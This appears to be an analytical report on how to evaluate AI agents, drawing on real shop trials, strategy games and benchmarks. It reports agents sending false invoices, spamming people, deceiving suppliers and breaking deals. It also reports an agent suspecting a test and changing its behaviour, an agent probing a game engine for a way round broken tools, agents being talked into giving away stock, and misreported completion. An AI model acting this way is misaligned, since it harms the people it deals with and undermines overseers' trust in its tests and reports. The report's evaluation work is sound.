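By this measure, the models can now run a shop competently. Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, makes a similar claim about the real vending machine at Anthropic's office. He told Fortune that after a year he didn't think humans could "do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no profit figures and his company sells this kind of work, but his claim is consistent with the improvement in Project Vend.

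The results for larger businesses are less encouraging. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop managed by Luna, a Claude-based agent with $100,000 to spend. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* put its spending at about $13,000 in the spring. The news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reported after a visit that the balance had fallen to $60,000 by September and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

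Many new shops lose money at first, and there is no shop with a human manager to compare this one with. It is hard to tell how much of the work Luna does. One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store and "there's an AI that has a checklist". Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised it for being flexible about time off.

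Luna also had trouble keeping to its own decisions. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna wrote a policy on lateness and then forgot it. An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal. Pandey reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that humans reviewed and carried out the decision. Luna's forgotten policy resembles the unfulfilled plans in the Civilization VI diaries, although one incident doesn't show how often such lapses happen.

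Andon Labs also has an agent running a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives an upbeat account of its start, and the café has passed a labour inspection. But Petersson told Fortune that the agents do better in simpler operations, and that vending machines remain one of their best businesses.

Two recent trials gave agents real money and let them choose their own business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Muse paused its own work for more than 40 hours straight.

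In December, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on a more controlled trial. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help. They could not contact strangers to make sales, and they had to deliver each product within 24 hours. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money. Five of them made 11 sales in total and together lost $1,013, about half of it in a business that printed funeral programmes.

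GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little. It sold nothing, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, leads the Vending-Bench 2 table, but it turned $500 into $15,515, which takes a lot of selling. The two first places are therefore weak evidence that the simulation predicts real results. The size of a loss over 77 hours is also a poor measure of business skill, and a human founder might have lost money in that time too.

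A low score in a simulation can also mislead. Claude Fable 5.2 finished only 12th in Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' results. The model suspected a test and recalled details of the published paper, including how the simulation calculates demand. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model assumed the testers had arranged it. It placed small orders, so it never qualified for wholesale prices. If it ordered cautiously because it suspected a test, its rank is a poor guide to how it would run a shop it believed was real.

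A comparison may soon be possible, because Luna now runs on Fable 5.2. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows $26,247.21 on Luna's screen in December, but the amount is unlabeled, so it is unclear whether it is the shop's remaining money.

AI agents have been dishonest in both simulations and real work. In the September simulations, Andon Labs found that all three new models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up past prices, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In an earlier simulation, competing agents agreed on minimum prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the agreement it had proposed, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Qwen's false invoices show that an agent told to make money may also deceive real people. Because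 the models and instructions differed, these cases are a reason to check a particular agent for dishonesty, but they don't show how often it would occur.

### A simulation checked against real sales

Researchers can also improve a simulation by checking its parts against records. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, built a simulated network of 20 vending machines from six months of sales at 99 real ones. They then held back eight weeks of data from 67 machines and tested how well the simulation reproduced the sales, using this measure of error:

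error = Σ|actual sales − simulated sales| ÷ Σ actual sales

The error for a single machine in a single week was 47 per cent, lower than the 56 per cent error from assuming that each machine would sell as much as it had over the previous four weeks. Estimated total sales were within 0.7 per cent of the real figure, because overestimates for some machines cancelled out underestimates for others.

The check did not cover how customers react to prices. Shi and colleagues chose the values for price sensitivity themselves, and they are fairly high. At a typical setting, a 10 per cent price rise makes a product about 25 per cent less attractive to buyers. An agent that learns to set good prices in AutoVend has therefore learned to do so for assumed customer behaviour, which may or may not match that of real customers.

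Each agent started with 40,000 yuan and ran the network for 180 simulated days. For comparison, the researchers wrote a conventional stock-control program that uses fixed rules and no language model.

| Manager | Final assets (yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 |
| Stock-control program | 210,970 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 |
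| Kimi K3 | 91,520 |

Every agent made a profit, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program. The failures were often mundane. In one run, Kimi K3 tried to ship products the warehouse did not have, and the simulation rejected all 49 of its requests. In another, DeepSeek paid 35 yuan for a visit to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit.

The final assets leave out the cost of running the models, which Shi and colleagues report separately. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek, and its assets grew by about 2.9 times as much. A buyer who looked only at the simulated profit could overlook the cost of running the model, which exceeded revenue at Andon Market.

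AutoVend compares simulated demand with real demand, but its agents did not run the real machines. Its simulated customers follow an equation, so they cannot ask for a discount. The paper offers good evidence about how the agents manage stock under those conditions, but very little about how they would deal with people.

### Why foreign policy resists testing

A shop at least produces a profit or a loss that researchers can compare with a simulation. Pozniak and Sania give three reasons why a similar comparison is much harder in foreign policy:

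- Representation: testers can't write down all the possible situations and moves. *Diplomacy* has a fixed board and a limited set of legal orders. Real negotiators can invent a new kind of deal or dissolve the institution that enforces the rules.
- Inference: testers often can't establish what was true. If a state moves troops to a border and then withdraws them, it may have been bluffing, or a warning may have worked. Its leaders have reasons to mislead everyone about which it was.
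- Specification: testers can't define success without taking a political position. Sanctions might weaken a rival but also raise prices at home and annoy an ally, and governments disagree about how much each of these matters.

The third problem would remain even if governments opened their archives. Pozniak and Sania therefore want tests to reward a system for showing the trade-offs and the uncertainty.

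The literature screen covered titles and abstracts from 2018 to April 2026 and found only 12 relevant papers among nearly 80,000 records. Language models helped classify 1,370 candidates. A check of 500 records that the search had rejected found none that had been wrongly rejected.

Of the 12 papers, seven used substitutes such as *Diplomacy* and Civilization. Pozniak and Sania count the other five as direct evaluations, but two of those are simulations, the crisis simulation by Rivera and colleagues and the Taiwan wargame by Lamparth and colleagues. At most three papers, then, could have measured performance in real foreign-policy work. The screen could have missed papers whose abstracts don't mention the subject, and governments may have run tests that they keep secret.

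Pozniak and Sania propose testing small, bounded parts of the work instead of a general talent for diplomacy. Their examples include mapping each party's interests, spotting signs of escalation, listing policy options, reviewing a draft agreement and tracking whether the parties comply with it. For each task, a written card would describe what material the system receives, what the person does and how testers score the result. It would also list the questions that no test can settle.

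To test an agent that reviews draft treaties, for example, testers could change several obligations in an old draft. They could then count how many of the changes the agent finds and how many false alarms it raises, and check whether it refers ambiguous clauses to a lawyer. They would know the right answers because they made the changes. They could also give the same draft to lawyers working alone and to lawyers working with the agent, the kind of comparison Pozniak and Sania recommend.

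This approach improves construct validity by using the test to support a much narrower conclusion. Passing shows that an agent can review drafts, but it isn't evidence about whether the agent should advise on a war. Leaving people to combine the parts is sensible, but it is also the proposal's weak point. If the agent omits a country from its map of interests, every policy option based on that map may have the same gap, even if the agent does well on each task separately. Testing people and agents together on a sequence of tasks would be the best way to find such errors.

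### Are games harder or easier than work?

Some features of games probably make agents look worse than they would at work. An opponent in a strategy game tries to exploit every mistake, while most suppliers and colleagues want the job to succeed. The Civilization VI agents also had an awkward interface with no map, and the Risk agents had little time to plan. An employer can supply a better display, allow more time and give the agent someone to ask. Project Vend supports this argument, because results improved after Claudius got better tools and compulsory checks.

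But real workplaces have awkward interfaces too. Petersson joked to Fortune that no coffee machine comes with a software connection for agents, and Luna depends on staff and photographs for information about what is on its shop floor.

Other features make games easier than real work. The rules are fixed and usually available in writing, whereas Claudius didn't know about the law on onion contracts. The goal is also clear in a game, but a shop has to make money while obeying employment law and treating its customers fairly, and nobody gives the agent a formula for weighing these against one another. Few games let an outsider tamper with the agent's instructions, although the fake administrator's messages in *Diplomacy* are an exception. In real work, Wall Street Journal reporters testing one of the vending agents talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot.

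Neither argument holds for every job. A game with a ruthless opponent probably exaggerates the difficulty of reordering printer paper from a trusted supplier. A game without outsiders is likely to make answering the public look too easy. It is more useful to compare particular features of the game and the job: who can contact the agent, what they gain by misleading it, how many requests arrive at once and how soon a mistake becomes visible.

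Vendo's trial with about 25 Fortune journalists shows why these features need separate tests. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that claimed official approval for a request. But it lost track of several orders when dozens arrived together, and had to buy everything the night before the conference, with the goods arriving just in time. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent was "really good" at a single task but became overwhelmed by a hundred at once. A simulation with one well-behaved customer at a time would not have revealed that weakness, nor would a security test that checked only whether the agent could spot a forgery.

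## Which game failures should count against deployment?

After an agent loses a game, a team might fix a tool, buy a stronger model, restrict what the agent can do, or ignore the result. The right response depends on which of four broad causes led to the failure.

| Cause | Example from a war game | What it implies for deployment | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault of the harness | An order to move troops has no effect | Little about the model, but a real risk if the job will use the same software | Fix the tool and repeat the game |
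| Lack of capability | The agent sees enemy troops gathering and can't work out where they will attack | The agent should not do work that needs this skill | A stronger model, more help from the harness, or an easier job |
| Harmful tendency | The agent could settle a dispute through trade and bombs a city instead | The agent may do something similar at work, and more skill could make the harm worse | Different instructions or a different model, with firm limits outside the model |
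| Conduct proper only in a game | The agent bluffs about its plans, as the rules allow | Little, unless the agent also bluffs in a test that resembles the job | None, but repeat the test with a realistic story |

Other schemes sort failures by where they appear in the log. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for example, divides them into failures of reasoning, control flow and action. An agent that keeps repeating a step has a control-flow failure. An engineer can use that label to find the step, but the loop might come from a tool that returns out-of-date information or from a model that fails to detect that it has finished. A buyer needs to know which, because the failure counts against the model only in the second case.

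### Telling the causes apart

The best way to detect a harness fault is to change the harness and keep the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, did this with four general-purpose harnesses and four main models on six sets of tasks, and collected 52,168 records of agents at work. The ranking of the harnesses changed from model to model, so a fault may belong to a particular pairing. To find such pairings, they measured how often each agent finished normally with a result that testers could score, whether or not it was correct. They then compared each pairing with what the averages predict:

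pairing effect = pairing's rate − model's average − harness's average + overall average

Suppose model A finishes 90 per cent of its runs in one harness and 80 per cent in another, while model B finishes 85 and 45 per cent. The overall average is 75 per cent, so B's result in the second harness is 30 points below it. Model B averages 65 per cent across the two harnesses, which accounts for 10 of those points, and the second harness averages 62.5 per cent across the two models, which accounts for another 12.5. The remaining 7.5 points come from the combination of that model with that harness.

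A raw failure rate can badly mislead, as the Chinese chess endgames show. According to *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, when agents had a full view of the board, 76.1 per cent of their failed attempts were losses on the board. When the harness restricted their view, 28.2 per cent of failures were forfeits for invalid or missing actions. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 had 357 restricted attempts each and forfeited 310 and 313 of them before making a move. Those forfeits show that the two models could not use this interface, but they are almost no evidence of how well the models play Chinese chess.

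Researchers can test whether an agent lacks a capability by giving it the correct answers to the earlier steps of a task and checking whether it can then complete the last one. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses this method on models that handle images as well as text. If a model does much better with those answers, the fault was in the earlier steps, but if it still fails, it probably lacks the skill for the last step.

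An agent may also have a skill but use it unreliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a lack of skill from unreliability by measuring a ceiling, the share of tasks solved at least once, and a floor, the share solved on every attempt. In its example, a model solves nine of ten tasks on all four attempts, so both figures are 90 per cent. If it later solves six tasks every time and the rest never, both figures fall to 60 per cent and it has lost capability. If it still solves nine tasks at least once but none every time, the ceiling stays at 90 per cent, the floor falls to zero, and it has become less reliable. Retries and checks can help with unreliability, but they can't give a model a skill it lacks.

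Asking the agent why it acted as it did is a poor shortcut. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents made decisions in pairs and then said who was responsible, but their answers had little connection with how much they had compromised.

Changes to the harness may make up for a skill the model lacks. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) matches each kind of missing skill with such changes, including help for a model that loses track of information in a long record. Andrews and colleagues suggest scheduled checks and a list of open commitments for their Civilization VI agents, but have not tested either.

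A model with harmful tendencies needs limits that it can't change. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examines 15 academic designs for trading agents, which moved decisions into a language model without keeping the hard limits that markets used to place on them. A cap on order size, for example, would hold regardless of the reasoning behind a larger order. The paper's strictest requirements apply where the agent's output becomes a real action.

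### The Portugal game

The title of Wilkinson's blog post refers to a game in which an agent running on Claude played Portugal. By mid-game, the agent had the dominant trade network and allies on every border, and was close to a diplomatic victory. It then discovered that French culture had spread to every city on the map. To stop France from winning through culture, it spent about fifty turns on a nuclear programme. It destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear devices on turn 305, but France still won through diplomacy.

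The Portugal game probably came before the 23 benchmark runs, which Andrews and colleagues carried out between 2 and 18 April 2026. Wilkinson writes that "every tool it had built to respond failed". An agent building tools as it played fits the period when he was developing the harness, whereas the benchmark runs used one fixed version. The game is therefore better treated as an anecdote from development than as one of the benchmark's 20 defeats.

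The broken tools were faults in the harness. According to Glama's *civ6-mcp* documentation, each tool writes a short program and runs it inside the game. If that program is wrong, a good decision has no effect. These faults seem to have been common early on, since only four of 19 development games reached a natural end. An organisation with different, well-tested tools can largely disregard them, but one that has just written its own tools should expect similar faults and find out what its agent does when a tool fails.

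The agent's fixation on culture is more worrying. It had come close to a diplomatic victory itself, so it had reason to know that a rival could win that way. If the benchmark's victory tool also worked in the Portugal game, the agent could have seen the danger by calling it once.

Wilkinson's account doesn't settle whether the agent lacked the capability or tended to stay with one problem. A tester could reload a position from before the bombing, add France's diplomatic progress to the text the model receives every turn, and let the agent play on. If it changed course, its original mistake was not checking France's progress. If it still built bombs, it was bad at weighing one threat against another, and showing it more information would not be enough.

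The harness may also have contributed to the failure. Its current version has tools for reading and voting on resolutions in the World Congress, where players can win diplomatic points. An agent without working versions of those tools might not have been able to stop France even if it had noticed the threat.

When the agent had no working way to launch its weapons, it probed the game engine for one. Whether this was a harmful tendency depends on what it had permission to do. Wilkinson had connected to the game through a debugging port and used Claude both to play and to write missing tools, so looking inside the engine was arguably part of the job. The engine enforces the game's rules, according to Glama, so a launch found this way would presumably still have been a legal move.

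The same behaviour would be alarming in a company's accounts department, for example if the approved payment tool failed and the agent searched the bank's software for another way to send the money. A tester could check for this by breaking a tool on purpose, telling the agent to use only the listed tools and report any fault, and watching what it does. The cheating in Palisade Research's chess test is reason enough to check, even though the Portugal game can't settle whether an agent would behave this way.

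Although the bombing is the most memorable part of the game, it is probably the least informative. Civilization VI allows nuclear weapons, and a player that refused to use them would be at a disadvantage, so the strike is weak evidence of whether the agent would recommend attacking a real city. But the agent may have a general habit of choosing the most destructive option left when gentler ones fail. A tester could check for this habit in a fictional scenario about ordinary work, for example by having the agent deal with a supplier that ignores every polite purchasing request and seeing whether the agent resorts to threats.

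### Five questions about a failure

Once a team has a likely cause, five questions help it decide how much the failure should count:

1. Does it recur across seeds and models?
2. Does it survive clear instructions?
3. Does it survive a change of story?
4. Does the real task share the feature that caused it?
5. Could the real error be undone?

A seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a game, such as the map. One failure on one seed may be bad luck. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) argues similarly that one wrong answer in mathematics does not show that a model is weak at reasoning, but repeated errors on similar problems do. It also matters whether other models fail in the same way, because if only one does, the buyer can choose another. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) found large differences in strategic ability among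 ten models and across the five games they played.

There is a fairly good case for counting the benchmark's missed victory checks against deployment, since they occurred in three of the four model families. But the reported games use only two scenarios, each with a fixed seed, so it is unclear how much the missed checks depend on the map. Nobody has reported repeating the Portugal game from the same position.

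If a clear instruction removes a failure, the failure is easy to fix, although the team has to confirm that the fix still works in the full harness. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes a weakness that seems harder to remove. Two language models played a card game with the same information and list of legal moves as agents trained specifically for it. The strongest move for gaining time is to play an Attack card while already owing turns, and the prompt stated the rule for doing so. The trained agents played 31.9 per cent of their attacks this way, compared with 3.7 per cent for Gemma-4-31B and 0.6 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

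The testers could read every reply, and illegal moves were extremely rare, so the harness is an unlikely explanation. Some players had more chances to make the move than others, which may account for some of the gap. The prompt also stated the rule without telling the models to use it. A stricter test would recommend the move.

To help identify conduct that belongs only in a game, a tester can change the story while keeping the choices and consequences the same, for example by replacing rival states with competing suppliers. If the agent stops lying, its lies may have been part of playing the game, but if it still lies, the tendency is more general. One new story is not enough, because incidental details can also affect behaviour. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, a simple description of the agent's character changed how much risk it took. A deadline made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive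 in Payne's nuclear crises. Romero and colleagues propose measuring tendencies more systematically, by using instructions to push the model to different points on a scale from −3 to +3 and then estimating the strength of its tendency from its answers.

The fourth question is about the cause of the failure, which may have little to do with the game's subject. The agent playing Portugal had to request every piece of information and faced a danger that grew slowly. A hospital agent that must request each test result shares both features, while one that receives all its results on one page does not share the first. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) argues that an organisation should repeat the test procedure in its own setting rather than carry over the numbers from the original benchmark.

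An error that can be undone does less harm, though it may be just as likely. The Civilization VI harness includes tools for saving and reloading a game, so even the destruction of Toulouse was reversible. Outside games, an agent can withdraw a draft contract before anyone signs it, but it can't recall a missile, and cancelling a payment may depend on the recipient's goodwill. An agent with a known weakness may still be useful if the harness lets it prepare only actions that someone can reverse.

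### How much one result should change the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should move an earlier estimate. It is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the result if the agent has the weakness, divided by the chance of seeing it if the agent does not.

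Suppose a team thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an agent would miss slow threats at work. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The agent then fails a game that loosely resembles the work. An agent with the weakness would fail this game 80 per cent of the time, but an agent without it would still fail 40 per cent, perhaps because the rules are confusing. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2, so the odds rise to 0.5 and the probability to 33 per cent.

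In a game that closely resembles the work, an agent without the weakness might fail only 10 per cent of the time. A failure there multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the probability to 67 per cent. Passing also counts:

| Game | Result | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the weakness at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely similar | Fail | 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 | 33% |
| Loosely similar | Pass | 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.33 | 8% |
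| Closely similar | Fail | 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 | 67% |
| Closely similar | Pass | 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22 | 5% |

These inputs are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends estimating the numerator by running the test on a reference model known to have the problem. For the denominator, a team could test an agent or a person who already does the job acceptably. Without such references, the team is guessing, but writing the guesses down at least lets others challenge them.

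The rule also shows why the cause of a failure matters. If a broken tool would have defeated any agent, both probabilities in the ratio are close to 1, and the failure is almost no evidence about the model. A second defeat caused by the same broken tool adds no further evidence. A pass is weaker evidence if agents with the weakness can recognise the test and behave better during it. If they passed the closely similar game half the time instead of 20 per cent of the time, a pass would lower the estimate only to 12 per cent.

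### Should failures weigh more than successes?

Many people would give one serious failure more weight than a long run of successes, which is somewhat reasonable. If an agent sends money to a fraudster in a test, we know it can do so, whereas a hundred proper payments don't prove that it never would.

*AgentStripes* (2026) rates agents on 40 capabilities. A weakness in any of nine of them can hold an agent below the level its overall score would earn. This is reasonable for skills that others can't replace. For example, being excellent at ordering stock doesn't make an agent safe if it obeys forged instructions.

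However, a failure is not always stronger evidence than a pass. In the loosely similar game, a failure doubles the odds that an agent has the weakness, while a pass divides them by three, so the pass is stronger evidence. A failure is stronger only when the failure rate of agents with the weakness is closer to 50 per cent than the rate of agents without it. In the closely similar game, these rates are 80 and 10 per cent, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

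Kaur's figures contain a more surprising example. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of prompts, and a test of 520 prompts finds one harmful answer. The higher rate would produce about five on average and the lower rate between two and three, so finding only one is evidence for the lower rate. If the possible rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, finding one is evidence for the higher rate, and that evidence is about 1.7 times as strong as the evidence that finding none would give for the lower rate.

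The intuition that failures matter more seems to come mainly from the harm they can cause. Kaur accounts for that harm separately, in the threshold for deployment. If deploying an unfit agent would be L times as harmful as delaying a fit one, a team should deploy only when the odds of unfitness are at most 1 ÷ L. With L at 5, that means a probability of about 17 per cent or less, so passing the loosely similar game would be enough. With L at 100, the limit is about 1 per cent, and a single pass in either game would be far from enough. A team that also gives failures extra weight as evidence counts the harm twice.

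The strongest case against giving failures extra weight is that testers who keep trying new tricks will eventually make almost any agent look unfit, and most people too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the results of such hostile tests depend on who the testers are, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. In one of Kaur's examples, 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones fail a test. A failure on it would raise the team's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 20 per cent to only 21.

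Successful attacks on the agent shouldn't be ignored, but they need a comparison. The team can get one by giving the same test to whoever does the work now. If experienced staff resist tricks that fool the agent, the agent's failure is informative. If both fall for them, the failure isn't a reason to prefer the staff, but it may still be a reason to give neither sole authority over large payments, provided that real attackers would have similar opportunities.

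Testers can cause the same distortion without being hostile if they run many games and report the most dramatic. Suppose a tester picked the Portugal game as the worst of the 19 development games, and a sound agent has a 10 per cent chance of failing that badly in any one game. If the games are independent, the sound agent has an 86 per cent chance of at least one such failure (1 − 0.9¹⁹), and an agent with the weakness is almost certain to have one. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.2, so the failure raises the estimate from 20 per cent to only 22.

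## Do more capable models make the old failures irrelevant?

Most of the models in the published game studies already have successors. The Civilization VI agents of April 2026 ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while an organisation choosing an agent in December would consider Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the older agents' failures have disappeared, but others recur in tests of the newest models, and a few could do more damage in a more capable agent.

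### Failures that vanish with the next model

The clearest case of old failures disappearing comes from agents that write game-playing programs. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave each agent a description of a game, a raw interface to it and an empty file, and let it work in a single session with no stated time limit. The finished program then played without the model's help in test games the agent had never seen. The games included an unpublished dungeon game, the war game StarCraft II and Freeciv, an open-source game similar to Civilization.

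| Share of test games won | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon game | 39.0% | 84.8% | 97.9% |
| StarCraft II, "Elite" opponent | 0% | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, strongest opponent, which gets unfair advantages | – | 0% | 69% |
| Freeciv, one opponent of normal strength | – | 4.7% | 100% |

When an agent fails because it lacks a skill, the result describes only that model and may be out of date before the study is published. For example, every Fable 5 program lost to the strongest StarCraft opponent. A tester could reasonably have concluded that the task was out of reach, but that conclusion lasted only until the next generation of models.

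The new skill is narrower than the table suggests, though, because a perfect score in one setting was a poor predictor of results in similar settings. Astra's Freeciv programs won 74 per cent of decided games under seven other sets of conditions, and did worse mainly when a second opponent joined. Its programs for the Elite opponent won at most one game in six against a considerably harder opponent.

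### Longer tasks and whole working days

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take, then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can safely run unattended.

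Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it can do half of all programming tasks of that length. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 5.3 to 66 hours. At 80 per cent success, the leading model's horizon at around that time was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Opus 4.6 also won the most Civilization VI games, but it carried out less than half of its written plans within ten turns. Its ability to do long programming tasks evidently didn't lead it to pay attention to events beyond its own cities.

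By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The leading horizon had been doubling about every four months. If it kept that pace from February to November, it would now be roughly 57 hours at 50 per cent success and 5.5 hours at 80 per cent, but those figures are projections.

The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional increases in the horizon can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was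 much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's November update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities are also getting harder to measure. Progress is fastest where software can check the answer. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on such tasks. Models lag behind on work that needs judgement. When they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

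METR's tasks are also self-contained, unlike most jobs. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested agents on something closer to an office job. It simulates 56 companies, each with a nine-hour working day, nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues. There is also a company handbook, which runs to 29 documents according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent handles routine duties while advancing a project that spans several departments and includes parts only colleagues can complete. New events keep arriving. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action.

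Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent. Of the 18 models, 13 solved fewer than 20 per cent. If each day counts once, Fable's margin of error is about 12 points either way, so luck might explain its lead over Gemini but not its lead over those 13. That spread is a good reason to distrust general statements about what "frontier models" can do in an office. The colleagues follow scripts written in advance, as *CoworkerBench* (2026) notes, so they are probably easier to deal with than real ones.

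Models score lower on two other tests with strict standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from simulated projects that last several weeks and whose facts are scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The top model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3 per cent of the tasks.

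### Why a high average still produces bad days

If an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore raises its chance of getting a hundred steps all right from 37 to 90 per cent.

The same formula may explain part of the gap in ORGWorld. If a working day consisted of 100 such steps, a model that solved 20 per cent of days would be getting 98.4 per cent of steps right, and Fable 5.2, which solved 69.6 per cent of days, would be getting 99.6 per cent right. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, yet Fable solves more than three times as many days. Even Fable would have only a 16 per cent chance of solving five days in a row.

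METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If the 12-hour and 1-hour-10-minute horizons both belonged to one model, extending METR's curve would put that model's 99 per cent horizon at tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. Nobody has tested whether the curve holds that far out, so the estimate deserves little trust, but it illustrates how much shorter a 99 per cent horizon could be than a 50 per cent one.

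Real errors are not independent. An agent that notices a mistake can go back and fix it, so long jobs may go better than the formula predicts. Errors also cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. Clustering helps an organisation that can identify where the agent fails. If an agent gets every expenses claim right except those in foreign currency, staff can handle the foreign claims and leave it the others, whereas if it gets a random 1 per cent wrong, someone has to check them all.

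Studies that measure reliability separately from accuracy find that reliability improves more slowly, or at least less evenly. Rabanser and colleagues found that it improved only slightly across two years of models, while accuracy rose much more. Huang and Xiao found that sessions with the same model, game and settings could end very differently. In one easy version of Freeciv, two GPT-5.6 Sol sessions produced programs that won 12 and 16 of their 16 test games. A third session ran for about 190 hours, made 50,000 tool calls and tried about 300 versions of its program, but the program it produced won none.

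Results varied less between attempts once a model had mastered a game. Astra's three programs for normal Freeciv each won all 16 games, but its three for the strongest StarCraft opponent won 16, 5 and 12. More capable models are therefore more reliable on tasks well within their ability. But as models improve, managers are likely to give them harder work, where one attempt in three may again go badly wrong.

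### Questions nobody went back to

Leaving things undone looks like the old failure that has changed least. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 101 programming assignments, each set in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues. The agent started with a brief handoff note and had to find the rest of the requirements by asking people and reading workplace records. The two leading models passed about 63 per cent of the hidden tests that the new code was supposed to satisfy, but completed fewer than 8 per cent of the assignments.

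Missing information explains only part of this. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received all the requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 took 93 per cent of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64 per cent of the requirements that colleagues held. The agents tended not to ask again when a colleague put off answering. Of the requirements they reported as complete, 31 per cent failed their tests.

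The unfulfilled plans in the Civilization VI diaries were a similar failure, but the two studies measure different things, so they can't show whether this kind of failure has become rarer. Replanning is a less plausible explanation for Xuan's result, because the hidden tests set fixed requirements.

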